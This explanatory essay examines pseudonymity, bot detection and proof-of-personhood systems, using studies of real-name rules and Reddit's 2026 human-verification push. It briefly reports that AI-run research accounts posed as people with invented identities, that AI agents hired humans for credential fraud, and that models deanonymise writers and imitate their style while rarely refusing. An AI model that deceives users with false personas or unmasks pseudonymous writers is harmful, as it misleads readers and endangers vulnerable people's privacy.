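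Reddit began by using passkeys and Face ID to check that some accounts were run by humans, and was considering World ID, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. By November, Novaknown listed World ID among the accepted methods. Reddit CEO Steve Huffman promises in Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) that no method will reveal a user's real identity to Reddit, or their username and activity to an outside company.

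Many users were still unhappy. Some told Reddit they would leave if it made identity checks compulsory. Others feared that the system would mistake them for bots. One woman had lost an Instagram account that way and had not been able to recover it by sending in videos of herself. Users also worried that opponents could report people with unpopular views to force them through a check. Alexis Ohanian, who founded Reddit with Huffman, wrote on X that something had to be done about fake content but "I just don't know how to sell face-scanning to redditors", according to Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*.

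These objections show that some people dislike having to prove they are human more than they dislike bots. The objections come from people who chose to comment, so they don't show how most users feel.

British Reddit users already faced a stricter check. Since July 2025, they have had to submit a government document or a selfie to an outside company, Persona, to see adult material, according to FIDO Alliance's *Reddit Implements Mandatory ID Verification for UK Users Under Online Safety Act*. The check is meant to keep children out and doesn't show other readers who wrote a post.

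The March rules also allow AI-written text unless a community bans it. Huffman called AI writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)". Reddit wants users to assume that an unlabelled account belongs to a person. This could mislead them, as in the implied truth effect, because the account may belong to a bot that Reddit missed or to a person whose posts all come from a chatbot.

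### Results since March

Reddit has released figures on spam but apparently none on how many accounts it has checked or how many failed. In June, Huffman said Reddit blocks up to 23 million views of spam and cancels nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026). The blocked views never took place, so the figure for views depends on an estimate of how many people would have seen each item.

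A month later, Reddit reported that its updated detection systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, and that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20% in a year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, attributes the improvement to the AI detection systems. The human checks may have contributed, but they had been in place for only about three months of that year.

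Prices in the market for fake accounts are one independent way to judge whether the checks work. On 2 November, Novaknown found a comment from an established account on sale for 20 cents and an account registered in 2022 for 55.5 cents. Old accounts have some value because communities are suspicious of newcomers, as the cheap-pseudonym model predicts. If the checks had made fake accounts much harder to run, we would expect prices to have risen since March, but Novaknown gives no earlier prices. The sellers may also be exaggerating what they can deliver.

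Someone who buys an account also gets its posting history, so a long history is weaker evidence of a real person than it seems. Since 2025, Reddit has also let users hide their history, and moderators complained that bot farms were using this to conceal coordinated posting. One moderator suggested that only accounts at least a year old should be able to hide anything.

Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes brands that post disguised marketing on Reddit in the hope that ChatGPT or Gemini will repeat it. Such posts can succeed even if no human reader trusts them, so chatbots have given advertisers a new reason to plant them.

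Reddit has strong commercial reasons to persuade people that humans write its posts. Advertising brought in $847 million of its $895 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Google reportedly pays $60 million a year to use its posts. In a survey that Reddit commissioned in February 2026, 84% of its monthly American users said they felt more confident about a purchase after researching it there. A company's own survey deserves caution, but this one took place before the March announcement. If the results are roughly right, users already placed considerable trust in unnamed strangers without proof that they were human.

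Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, reports that Reddit will start testing a login-only version in the fourth quarter of 2026. Reddit wants to protect user engagement, target advertisements better and stop AI companies from copying posts. Readers would have to give Reddit more information about themselves without learning anything more about who wrote the posts.

Digg, an older rival that had recently relaunched, shut down in March 2026 before it could try anything similar. PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human* attributes the closure to Digg's failure to contain bots, and Engadget also blames bot spam. The closure suggests that bots can make a small forum unworkable, but not necessarily because members lose trust in unnamed authors. On a site where votes decide what everyone sees, bots can bury good posts even if members still trust one another.

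### Journalists who don't exist

Newspapers and magazines usually print writers' names, but several have printed the names of people who did not exist. In 2025, a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard sold articles to multiple publications. At least six, including Wired and Business Insider, had taken the articles down by August, according to the trade publication Press Gazette. The affair came to light after Blanchard offered Jacob Furedi, the editor of the magazine Dispatch, a story about a secretive training site in a former mining town in Colorado, and Furedi could find no evidence that the town existed.

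In its own account of the mistake, Wired said its editors grew suspicious when Blanchard would not provide the details that its payment system needed. Two AI detectors rated the article as probably human-written, and the editors concluded that it was invented only after looking more closely at the facts. Wired admitted that it had published the piece without proper fact-checking or a senior editor's review. Business Insider said it had strengthened its verification procedures.

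Two ordinary checks worked. Asking for payment details tested whether the writer was a real person, and looking for the town tested whether the story was true. A newsroom needs both because a real person can also make up a story. It can do both without publishing the writer's name, so a careful outlet can vouch for a contributor who has good reason to use a pseudonym.

A photo or video of someone's face is weaker evidence that they are real than it used to be. In *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation*, Ide and Sharma mention a widely shared Reddit post showing a selfie and an identity photograph made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. They also cite an experiment in which people detected fake videos with sound only about 66% of the time. A video call with a new contributor makes deception harder, but the editor should still telephone the people quoted in the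 article.

Editors, too, can invent journalists. *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists*, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network in November 2026, recounts an investigation by the news site Futurism into a company run by three Australian brothers. The company had bought dozens of legitimate publications and filled them with thousands of articles under more than 50 author personas, many with made-up credentials. When Futurism asked about the personas, the company deleted dozens of profiles and later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people".

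It then kept publishing AI-generated stories. Some carried the byline "editorial team", and others carried the names of real people and appeared faster than any human writer could plausibly produce them. A reader who insisted on a traceable author would have rejected the invented names but accepted the real ones, although those people probably hadn't written the articles either.

The case also complicates the idea that readers can fall back on known institutions. The publications were legitimate before the company bought them, and a regular reader might not notice the change of owner for months. In the variance model, a publication can keep its reputation while its α rises towards 1.

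GIJN distinguishes between outlets that use fake journalists deliberately, outlets that publish them through careless editing, and outlets fooled by a clever impostor. Better checks on contributors would help the last two, but would not stop a publisher who wants the fakes. Outsiders have to check those outlets, as Futurism did.

Kahn expects more newsrooms to encourage journalists to show their personality, but an invented author can be given a personality too. Outlets that want to prove their writers exist need evidence that a language model can't write.

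### How a site can confirm a person without learning a name

Proof of personhood is an attempt to supply this. The personhood credentials described by Adler and colleagues involve an issuer, a user and the sites that the user visits. A typical version works as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a government office or a company, checks once that somebody is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials.
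2. The person's phone receives a credential. This is a digital record with the issuer's signature, tied to a secret number that stays on the phone.
3. A site asks the person to prove that they are human.
4. The phone replies with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the site that a valid credential exists without showing the credential itself.
5. The site checks the calculation using a key that the issuer has published. It doesn't have to contact the issuer, so the issuer doesn't hear about the visit.

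The issuer knows that it gave the person a credential, and the site's operator knows that a visitor has one, but neither can tell from the proof which person visited which site.

This alone would not stop someone from opening 500 accounts, because all 500 proofs would be valid and the site could not detect that they came from the same phone. A per-site pseudonym solves this. The phone creates it by combining its secret number with the site's name in a one-way calculation, which always gives the same result for the same inputs but is practically impossible to reverse.

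Suppose a nurse joins a health forum, and her phone combines her secret number with the forum's name to produce the code 4C91. If she tries to open a second account there, her phone produces the same code, and the forum can refuse the account. The forum can also ban 4C91 permanently without knowing who she is. At an online marketplace, her secret number produces a different code, E07B. Even if the forum and the marketplace compare their records, they can't tell that the two codes belong to the same woman.

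This is a practical form of the irreplaceable pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick wanted. But it proves only that the nurse is one person. If she posts that her hospital falsifies records, readers still can't tell whether she works there or is even a nurse, unless somebody also issues a credential for that.

### What four designs reveal and how they fail

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) compares the main designs and proposes a new one. The comparison may somewhat favor Porcelli's own design, but it also describes that design's limits openly.

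| Design | Who checks the person, and how | What a site learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personhood credentials | An issuer the site trusts, by a method the proposal leaves open | A valid credential exists | It is a framework, and nobody has deployed it in full |
| World ID | A private company, by scanning the iris | A valid proof, with a code for that site or purpose | Everything rests on a body scan and one operator |
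| PACT | A service where the person already has an account, a subscription or a phone number | A valid proof, with a code that changes over time but not between sites | An attacker can buy the same things as an honest user |
| Clear Human Web | One registered issuer, using an EU digital identity wallet | A trusted issuer signed the visitor's token | It needs wallets that limit how many pseudonyms each person has |

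World ID is the furthest along. Its operator says it has verified about 18 million people. Users don't have to give a name or show a document, but they do have to visit one of the company's scanning devices and trust the company.

PACT, which Mozilla announced in June 2026, relies on things that are inconvenient to get in bulk, rather than on scans and documents. Some of these, such as phone numbers, are still fairly easy to get. Novaknown reports that in October 2026 a phone number that could open a TikTok account cost less than a cent, and one for X cost 31 cents. A long-standing paid subscription would be harder to fake in large numbers, so PACT's strength depends heavily on which relationships a site accepts.

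Porcelli also finds that, in the July 2026 draft of the protocol behind PACT, the code a site sees depends on the credential and the current period but not on the site. If the nurse used her credential at the health forum and the marketplace in the same period, both would see the same code and could tell that it came from the same person. The alternative is to let her use the credential on only one site per period. The draft is early, and adding the site's name to the calculation would fix this problem.

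The Clear Human Web uses the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer their residents by the end of December 2026. Each wallet holds a state-issued identity record. A token issuer asks the wallet to show that the record is valid, without revealing the holder's name or date of birth. The issuer then signs a limited number of tokens for the browser with a blind signature, the digital version of Friedman and Resnick's sealed envelope. The browser uses one token at the start of each session on a participating site. Because the issuer never saw the tokens it signed, it can't recognise them later, even if the site hands them over.

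The number of tokens sets a ceiling on fake visitors. In Porcelli's notation, N is the number of separate visitors that one person can appear to be on a site during one period, and issuer i gives out kᵢ tokens:

N ≤ Σ kᵢ

The sum covers every issuer that the site accepts. If it accepts two, and one gives 30 tokens and the other 20, a person can pose as at most 50 visitors. But users can currently get around this limit, because the issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, and the rules let users delete a pseudonym and make another. Someone who did this twice with both issuers could collect 150 tokens. Porcelli's preferred version would allow each person one pseudonym per site, but it needs features that no wallet yet offers.

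With the tokens available today, a forum can admit people to read, but it can't recognise a troublemaker who returns with another token. Porcelli accepts that comments, edits and votes would need the per-site pseudonyms of the later version.

Even with these tokens, sites can link visits from the same internet address unless people hide it with a tool such as Tor. A state that runs the issuer or obtains its records can see who collects tokens and how often, but not where they use them. It can also cancel someone's identity record, which cuts off their supply of tokens at the next renewal. A dishonest issuer could sign tokens for machines, and every site that trusted the issuer would let those machines in.

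People without an EU wallet would have no way to prove they are human, so a site that admitted only token holders would exclude most of the world, as well as EU residents who don't own a suitable device. If audiences came to trust only confirmed humans, they would ignore many real people who had no way to be confirmed.

It isn't clear that people would accept such systems. Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people, many of whom were wary of personhood credentials because the technology was new and its risks were unknown. Their views depended on who issued the credential, what data the issuer wanted and what the credential was for. Some suggested government supervision. The sample is small, and the interviews focused on how people would prove themselves to a site rather than whether they would put more trust in a stranger who had done so.

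### Verified people who lend, sell or automate

All of these designs assume that the person who passed the check is the one using the account, and none can guarantee it. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that users may hand a verified account to an AI agent. Porcelli deliberately allows this in the Clear Human Web, where a program may use its owner's tokens and sites can't distinguish the program from the owner.

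People can also sell access to their verified accounts. Idena, an early system, verified humans by having them all take a test at the same time. Porcelli cites research showing that, in the best cases, organisers paid participants for the use of their accounts. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts, even though every account had a real human behind it.

Renting people's identities should at least cost more than buying old accounts. In another study that Porcelli cites, AI agents offered human workers a median of $25 for tasks that included credential fraud and getting past login checks. At that price, 1,000 rented identities would cost $25,000, compared with $555 for 1,000 Reddit accounts from 2022. The renter might also have to pay again each period. The $25 covers a mixture of tasks, so the price of a credential could be quite different. A cost of this size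 would probably deter someone selling vitamins, but not a government trying to influence an election.

Ide and Sharma's interviewees suggested ways to make lending credentials harder, such as expiry dates and repeated face or fingerprint checks. These would make it inconvenient to give a credential away permanently. But honest users would be scanned more often, and a seller willing to pass each new check could still let someone else use the credential.

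The Clear Human Web gives publishers a badge to show that a person vouches for their site. Porcelli states that the badge doesn't prove that this person wrote anything on the site or that the content is honest. Even an honest owner can therefore post synthetic content, and a publisher with an EU wallet could get a badge for a site full of invented journalists.

Novaknown argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed Reddit's check, since each had a researcher behind it and Reddit allows AI writing. This is probably right for passkeys, because one researcher could have unlocked any number of accounts. A strict limit of one account per person would have been more of an obstacle, though a single account could still have posted all 1,783 comments in four months, at about 15 a day. Anyone who opened its profile would have seen the same person giving different biographies in different threads,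 including as a Black man and as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The limit would have exposed the deception only if readers could see the account's history, which Reddit now lets users hide.

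## What identity requirements do to pseudonymous speech

If audiences demanded identifiable authors, platforms and governments would have a strong reason to require them. Several have already tried this, usually to reduce abuse and mostly before generative AI. Those attempts show how people write when they can be identified, which experiments on readers' trust can't show.

### South Korea's real-name rule

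According to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, incumbent politicians in South Korea worried about how unregulated comments would affect election results, and a 2004 law made people verify their identity before posting on election websites. In July 2007, after several cases in which anonymous users had exposed and attacked individuals, the government extended the rule to other large websites. In 2009, it lowered the size threshold to 100,000 daily users, and the number of websites under the rule rose from 37 to 153.

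Users usually proved their identity by giving their name and resident registration number, which a credit-rating agency checked. Most sites still let them post under a nickname, so readers saw pseudonyms as before, but the site kept a record that police could use to identify the writer. Online libel carried up to three years in prison.

Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, measured the rule's effect on two political forums: one on a popular web portal that used nicknames, and one run by a newspaper that already showed real names. The table gives the share of posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the rule began, and around the same date a year earlier.

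| Forum | Year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicknames | 2007 (rule begins) | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| Nicknames | 2006 (no rule) | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Real names | 2007 (rule begins) | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Real names | 2006 (no rule) | 6.9% | 5.2% |

Swearing fell on the nickname forum when the rule began and stayed level on the forum where people already used their names, as we would expect if the rule worked by making people feel identifiable. However, the last row shows a fall of 1.7 points without any rule, larger than the 1.5-point fall on the nickname forum in 2007. Two forums are too few to separate the rule's effect from ordinary changes in how heated political debate is.

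The rule also gave most large sites no new information about their members. These sites already verified identity at sign-up, and existing members didn't have to do anything. If the rule reduced swearing, it may have been because it reminded people that somebody could find them.

Cho and Kim also tracked a list of 52 slanderous expressions. By the paper's own counts, the share of posts on the nickname forum containing at least one fell from 31% to about 28%. The list included a vulgar nickname for the president and insults to other politicians, so the fall could mean less defamation or more caution about criticising people in power.

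The evidence on participation is mixed. In the first three weeks, daily posts on the nickname forum fell from 462 to 388, while the number of people posting barely changed. Over six months, posting more than doubled, but that period included a presidential election. *An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system* (Woo, Nah and Choi, 2010) found fewer posts, comments and participants, and more deleted posts, after the rule. Cho and Kim point out that this study covered only ten days on either side of the change.

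These figures suggest that people wrote less only briefly, but totals can't show who stopped writing. If a few dozen people with information that was dangerous to report left a forum with thousands of members, its monthly count would hardly change.

### Why the Constitutional Court struck it down

On 23 August 2012, the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the rule for large websites. It accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim and that identity checks were a suitable means. It also rejected the argument that the checks were a form of censorship, because they applied whatever a post said. The rule failed because the court thought it restricted speech far more than its benefits could justify:

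- The police could already trace most offenders through internet addresses and other evidence, and sites could remove or block illegal posts. A determined offender could defeat the rule by using someone else's name and number.
- Sites had to keep identity records until six months after a post came down. If a post stayed up, the record might stay for ever, and somebody could leak or misuse it.
- The regulator's own research showed no significant fall in insulting or defamatory posts. Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012) gives the regulator's figures, in which malicious comments made up 13.9% of the total in 2007 and only 0.9 points less in 2008.
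- Users could move to foreign websites or social networks, where the rule did not apply. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number often couldn't post at all.

The court treated anonymous and pseudonymous speech as part of freedom of expression. Such speech lets people without social or political power criticise the majority and the state, and lets opinions circulate without readers judging them by the writer's class, age or gender. The court also predicted that law-abiding people would fall silent, because someone who isn't sure what the law forbids may decide not to comment rather than hand over a registration number.

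Cho and Kim's results don't contradict the court's reading of the evidence. A drop of a point or two on one forum could easily go undetected in national figures, and even if the drop was real, the court had to weigh it against the burden on everyone who posted.

### Lasting pseudonyms at the Huffington Post

Koreans could keep their nicknames, so we can't learn from the rule what happens when readers see real names. The Huffington Post, an American news site, went further. It changed its identity rules twice between January 2013 and early 2015. Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, collected more than 45 million comments on over 50,000 of its articles from that period.

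| Period | What readers saw | What it took to open an account |
|---|---|---|
| Until December 2013 | Any name | Very little, so trolls could return under new names |
| December 2013 to June 2014 | Any name | A Facebook account |
| From June 2014 | The Facebook name and picture | A Facebook account |

The researchers measured the "cognitive complexity" of comments by counting certain kinds of words. Long words and words such as "because", "should" and "perhaps" raise a comment's score, while negations, exclusions such as "except" and expressions of certainty such as "absolutely" lower it. Earlier work found that this score correlates with how well people justify their opinions, but the score doesn't measure politeness or truth.

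Comments were most complex in the middle period, when people had pseudonyms they couldn't easily replace. Among the 47,657 people who commented both before and after this period began, complexity scores rose by 0.24 points. By comparison, speeches by government and opposition parties in the Swiss parliament differed by 0.32 points. Scores fell when the Huffington Post switched to Facebook names.

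The first change fits Friedman and Resnick's cheap-pseudonym model, in which people behave better when they can't discard a bad reputation. Some of the improvement may have come from trolls leaving. The average across all commenters rose by about 0.6 points, much more than the 0.24 among those who stayed, although Moore and colleagues think turnover explains little. The number of commenters fell steeply. The researchers read this as a sign that the site had removed fake accounts, but the data don't show how many honest people left.

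Moore and colleagues explain the later drop by a change in audience. Under a pseudonym, people were accountable to the site's other readers. With Facebook comments, they might also be writing in front of friends, relatives and colleagues. The researchers cite a study by Rossini that found people were 80% less likely to give reasons for their opinions on Facebook than on news sites.

The sample supports this explanation. The researchers could follow only 8,805 people into the last period, and these people had already chosen to use their Facebook picture on the site. Losing a pseudonym can't explain the fall in their scores, so the new audience is a more likely cause. But for the same reason, the study provides little evidence about people who did lose one. It also had no comparison site, and the moderators may have changed their practices at the same time.

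Even with these limits, the study is evidence that real names are not the only form of accountability. The best comments came when the site made new accounts harder to get and let people choose the names other readers saw.

### When a badge rewards false news

When audiences ask who wrote something, their worry is closer to falsehood than to abuse or poor argument. In *Cure or Poison?*, Wang, Pang and Pavlou (2021) studied false news on Weibo, which made identity verification compulsory in October 2011. Some users also got a public badge showing that they had passed.

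According to Gizmodo, the researchers started with about 5,000 users whom Weibo had caught posting false news, leaving out celebrities and opinion leaders, and analysed about 1,335 with fuller posting histories. They excluded news about politics or the government because Chinese censors might call true reports false. They also checked 200 of the flagged posts by hand and found that nearly all had been flagged correctly.

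Users posted less false news after verifying their identity if they received no badge for it. The benefit largely disappeared when verification came with a badge, and people who volunteered for verification with a badge posted more false news afterwards. In the 2017 conference version of the paper, Wang, Pang and Pavlou suggest that some malicious users passed the check with fake identities to gain the credibility it gave. In a later survey of US social media users, 66% said they would post suspicious news if a badge would help it get attention, compared with 43% without a badge.

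A verification badge gives liars more to gain from deception, as well as more to lose. In the experiments by Geels and colleagues, people found posts more credible once they had read what a verification badge meant. The more audiences trust sources with visible proof of identity, the more useful that proof is to someone who wants to deceive them. This problem would get worse if audiences trusted only sources traceable to identifiable humans.

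The study included only users who had posted false news at least once, so its result may not apply to ordinary users. Chinese law also allows up to seven years in prison for some false posts, so a verified user there may fear the state more than losing followers.

Another Chinese study, *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media*, found a clearer benefit. It compared two popular investment platforms that introduced real-name verification at different times. Information quality improved on the platform that introduced it first, relative to the other. False investment advice can lose readers money, and they can later see from prices who was wrong, so real names may do more to make writers careful there than in a political argument.

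### Whether the older results still apply

All these studies concern people writing their own posts, and much of what they measured no longer separates good contributors from bad ones. A language model can easily produce comments with no swearing and plenty of long words and uses of "because". If the Huffington Post repeated its experiment today, the complexity of comments might rise simply because more people were using chatbots.

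The middle arrangement at the Huffington Post also depended on Facebook accounts being inconvenient to replace. That is a weak barrier now that software can run many accounts at once. A forum would need a stronger limit on new names to get the same effect. Proof of personhood could provide that limit without revealing users' identities.

Human motives have presumably changed less. People still care what their employers, friends and the police might think, so real names probably make them more careful about abuse and honest criticism alike. The incentive that Wang and colleagues found is probably stronger now, because AI makes it easier for someone with a badge to produce false news.

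The studies show how identity requirements affect writers, but none measured whether readers trusted posts more under the new rules. A platform that introduced a requirement to win back its audience would be guessing about the effect on readers.

### Who needs a pseudonym and who pays for it

The argument over anonymity is hard to settle because the benefits and harms of anonymity come from the same feature. In *Anonymity, Pseudonymity, and Deliberation*, Moore gives the example of a teenager from a repressive religious community who can talk freely about his sexuality because nobody can expose him. Other people are free to send him cruel replies because nobody can expose them either.

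Whistleblowers may have the simplest case for concealing their names. A nurse who reports falsified records under her own name could lose her job before anyone investigates. But a colleague with a grudge could anonymously invent the same accusation at no risk, and the people accused wouldn't know who had accused them. A newspaper can protect both sides by checking the nurse's identity and documents and publishing without her name. She still has to trust the newspaper with her identity, though, and most complaints are too small for a newspaper to take up.

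Survivors of abuse often need to keep parts of their lives separate rather than be completely anonymous. A woman may want the members of a support group to know her for years without her former partner finding what she writes there. She can do this under a lasting pseudonym but not under her legal name. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* argues that a real name now reveals far more than it used to, because search engines and social media attach a large, permanent record to it.

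Support groups attract impostors, such as a woman who invented one illness after another. Her real name would not have exposed her, because a name doesn't show whether someone is ill. A group can check the fact that matters, as one for parents of premature babies did, without publishing anyone's name.

For dissidents, the danger comes from the state. Moore and colleagues cite the economist Timur Kuran, who argues that people under pressure misstate their views to fit in, so minority opinions either fade away or break out suddenly. On this argument, a real-name rule also harms readers, who get a false picture of what their neighbours think.

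Governments use false identities too. Gizmodo cites a report by the Oxford Internet Institute that found at least 81 countries using social media for propaganda. Compulsory identification is a poor defence against this, because a state that issues identity documents can give its own operators valid documents in false names, a protection its critics would not have.

The case for accountability is most persuasive when the pseudonym protects the stronger party. Moore and colleagues quote the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on misogynist abuse in an anonymous forum, where the abusers shielded their own lives while the women they wrote about suffered real-world consequences. Targets of such abuse may stop speaking in public, so a forum that protects anonymous speech can also lose speakers.

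The Constitutional Court preferred finding and punishing offenders afterwards to identifying everybody in advance. This spares the innocent majority, but it relies on the police taking complaints seriously, and a post can do its damage within hours. Forums can act faster by banning a pseudonym that its owner can't replace. To deal with false claims, they can also check what people write, as Wikipedia does with its unnamed contributors.

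On the evidence so far, lasting pseudonyms are a better choice than visible legal names for most discussion. They give people a reputation to lose, and nobody has shown that adding a visible legal name improves what people write. Serious threats and libel are exceptions, because the victim may need a court to reach the person responsible.

### When AI can name the writer

Desai and colleagues' paper of 1 December 2026 shows that platforms and laws are losing control over whether a writer stays hidden, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. They gave AI models single texts that were either private or too recent for the models to have seen in training, and asked who wrote them. The table shows how often Claude Fable 5.2 gave the right name or username.

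| Text | Author correctly named |
|---|---|
| Signed reviews for Nature Portfolio journals | 78% |
| Confidential reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference | 55% |
| Reddit comments, all users | 31% |
| Reddit comments, users with over 500 posts in that community in a year | 69% |
| Reddit comments, users with no earlier posts in that community that year | 2% |
| Fiction by authors without a profile on the book site Goodreads | 4% |

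The model is good at naming authors whose writing probably appeared many times in its training data, and bad at naming nearly everyone else. It named the author of 79% of comments in r/cpp, a Reddit community for programmers, but only 13% in r/AskAnthropology. Of the 281 comments by users it labeled as completely unfamiliar, it consistently named the author of 0.4%.

The model's stated confidence is also a fairly good guide to whether it is right. Answers with a stated confidence of at least 25% were correct 87% of the time. If someone tested 1,000 unsigned texts like the public ones in the study, about 250 answers would reach that level of confidence, and roughly 218 of them would be right. The other 32 would name the wrong person, who might have no way to prove they didn't write the text.

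This threatens pseudonymity even where no platform asks for a name, because a pseudonym works only while nobody can connect it to the person's other writing. If a researcher signs academic papers and criticises her employer under another name, the papers may be enough to identify her as the critic. Reddit's promise never to learn its users' names would not protect her, and deleting her old posts would not remove what models have already learned from them.

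The nurse is probably safer, since she has published little or nothing. Prolific writers, such as academics, journalists and well-known activists, are most at risk. For Reddit comments, the answer is only a username, which exposes a person if the account reveals who they are.

The number of people at risk seems to be growing quickly. Fable 5.2 named the author of 31% of the Reddit comments, while Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, named 17%. Developers could make their models refuse such requests, but the models rarely refused in the tests.

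Asking AI to disguise their style protects writers only partly. Rewriting reduced Opus 5.5's success at identifying writers from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments and from about 41% to 15% on confidential reviews that some of the researchers and their students had contributed. A rewritten text may also read like AI, and readers tend to trust a text less when they suspect AI wrote it. A whistleblower who uses AI to avoid being identified may therefore be trusted less.

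Readers gain much less from these guesses than writers lose. An employer may act on a guess that is probably right, but a reader can't use one to hold anyone to account. Models can also imitate people they can identify. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of 166 Reddit users who were very familiar to it and whom it had already identified from real comments. When it was then asked to judge its own imitations, it attributed at least one to the real user for 45% of the users. As imitation improves, a familiar style will be even weaker evidence of who wrote a text.

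### Laws that require names and laws that protect pseudonyms

Age checks are now the main way Western law pushes people to identify themselves online. They aim to keep children away from certain material, but the records can link adults to what they read or write under a pseudonym. Porcelli cites a study of American states with such laws, in which one company served more than 60% of the sites that checked ages. The company often collected face photographs, government documents and the name of the site the person wanted to visit, and this information could pass to other companies.

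The EU is promoting an age check that reveals less about the user. A provider confirms once that somebody is old enough, and the person's phone then shows websites only that fact. In the simpler version, the provider has seen every proof it issued, so it could help a site identify a visitor. The preferred version prevents this by using zero-knowledge proofs. In April 2026, the European Commission urged member states to make the system available by the end of the year.

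South Korean law has mostly moved towards protecting pseudonyms since 2012. On 28 January 2021, in the *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*, the Constitutional Court struck down a requirement for news sites to verify the identity of people who posted about parties or candidates. The court made an exception for boards run by public institutions, where it upheld identity checks by a majority of one in 2022, Choi Seok-jin reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

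The EU's digital identity wallet could discourage pseudonymous speech or protect it. The wallet will make it much easier to show an official identity online, so more sites may ask for one. But the regulation behind it lets people use pseudonyms they choose, and forbids sites to refuse them unless a law requires identification. Sites that want identity data from a wallet will have to register first, under rules that apply from 24 December 2026, so nobody yet knows how often they will ask for a name when a pseudonym would be enough.
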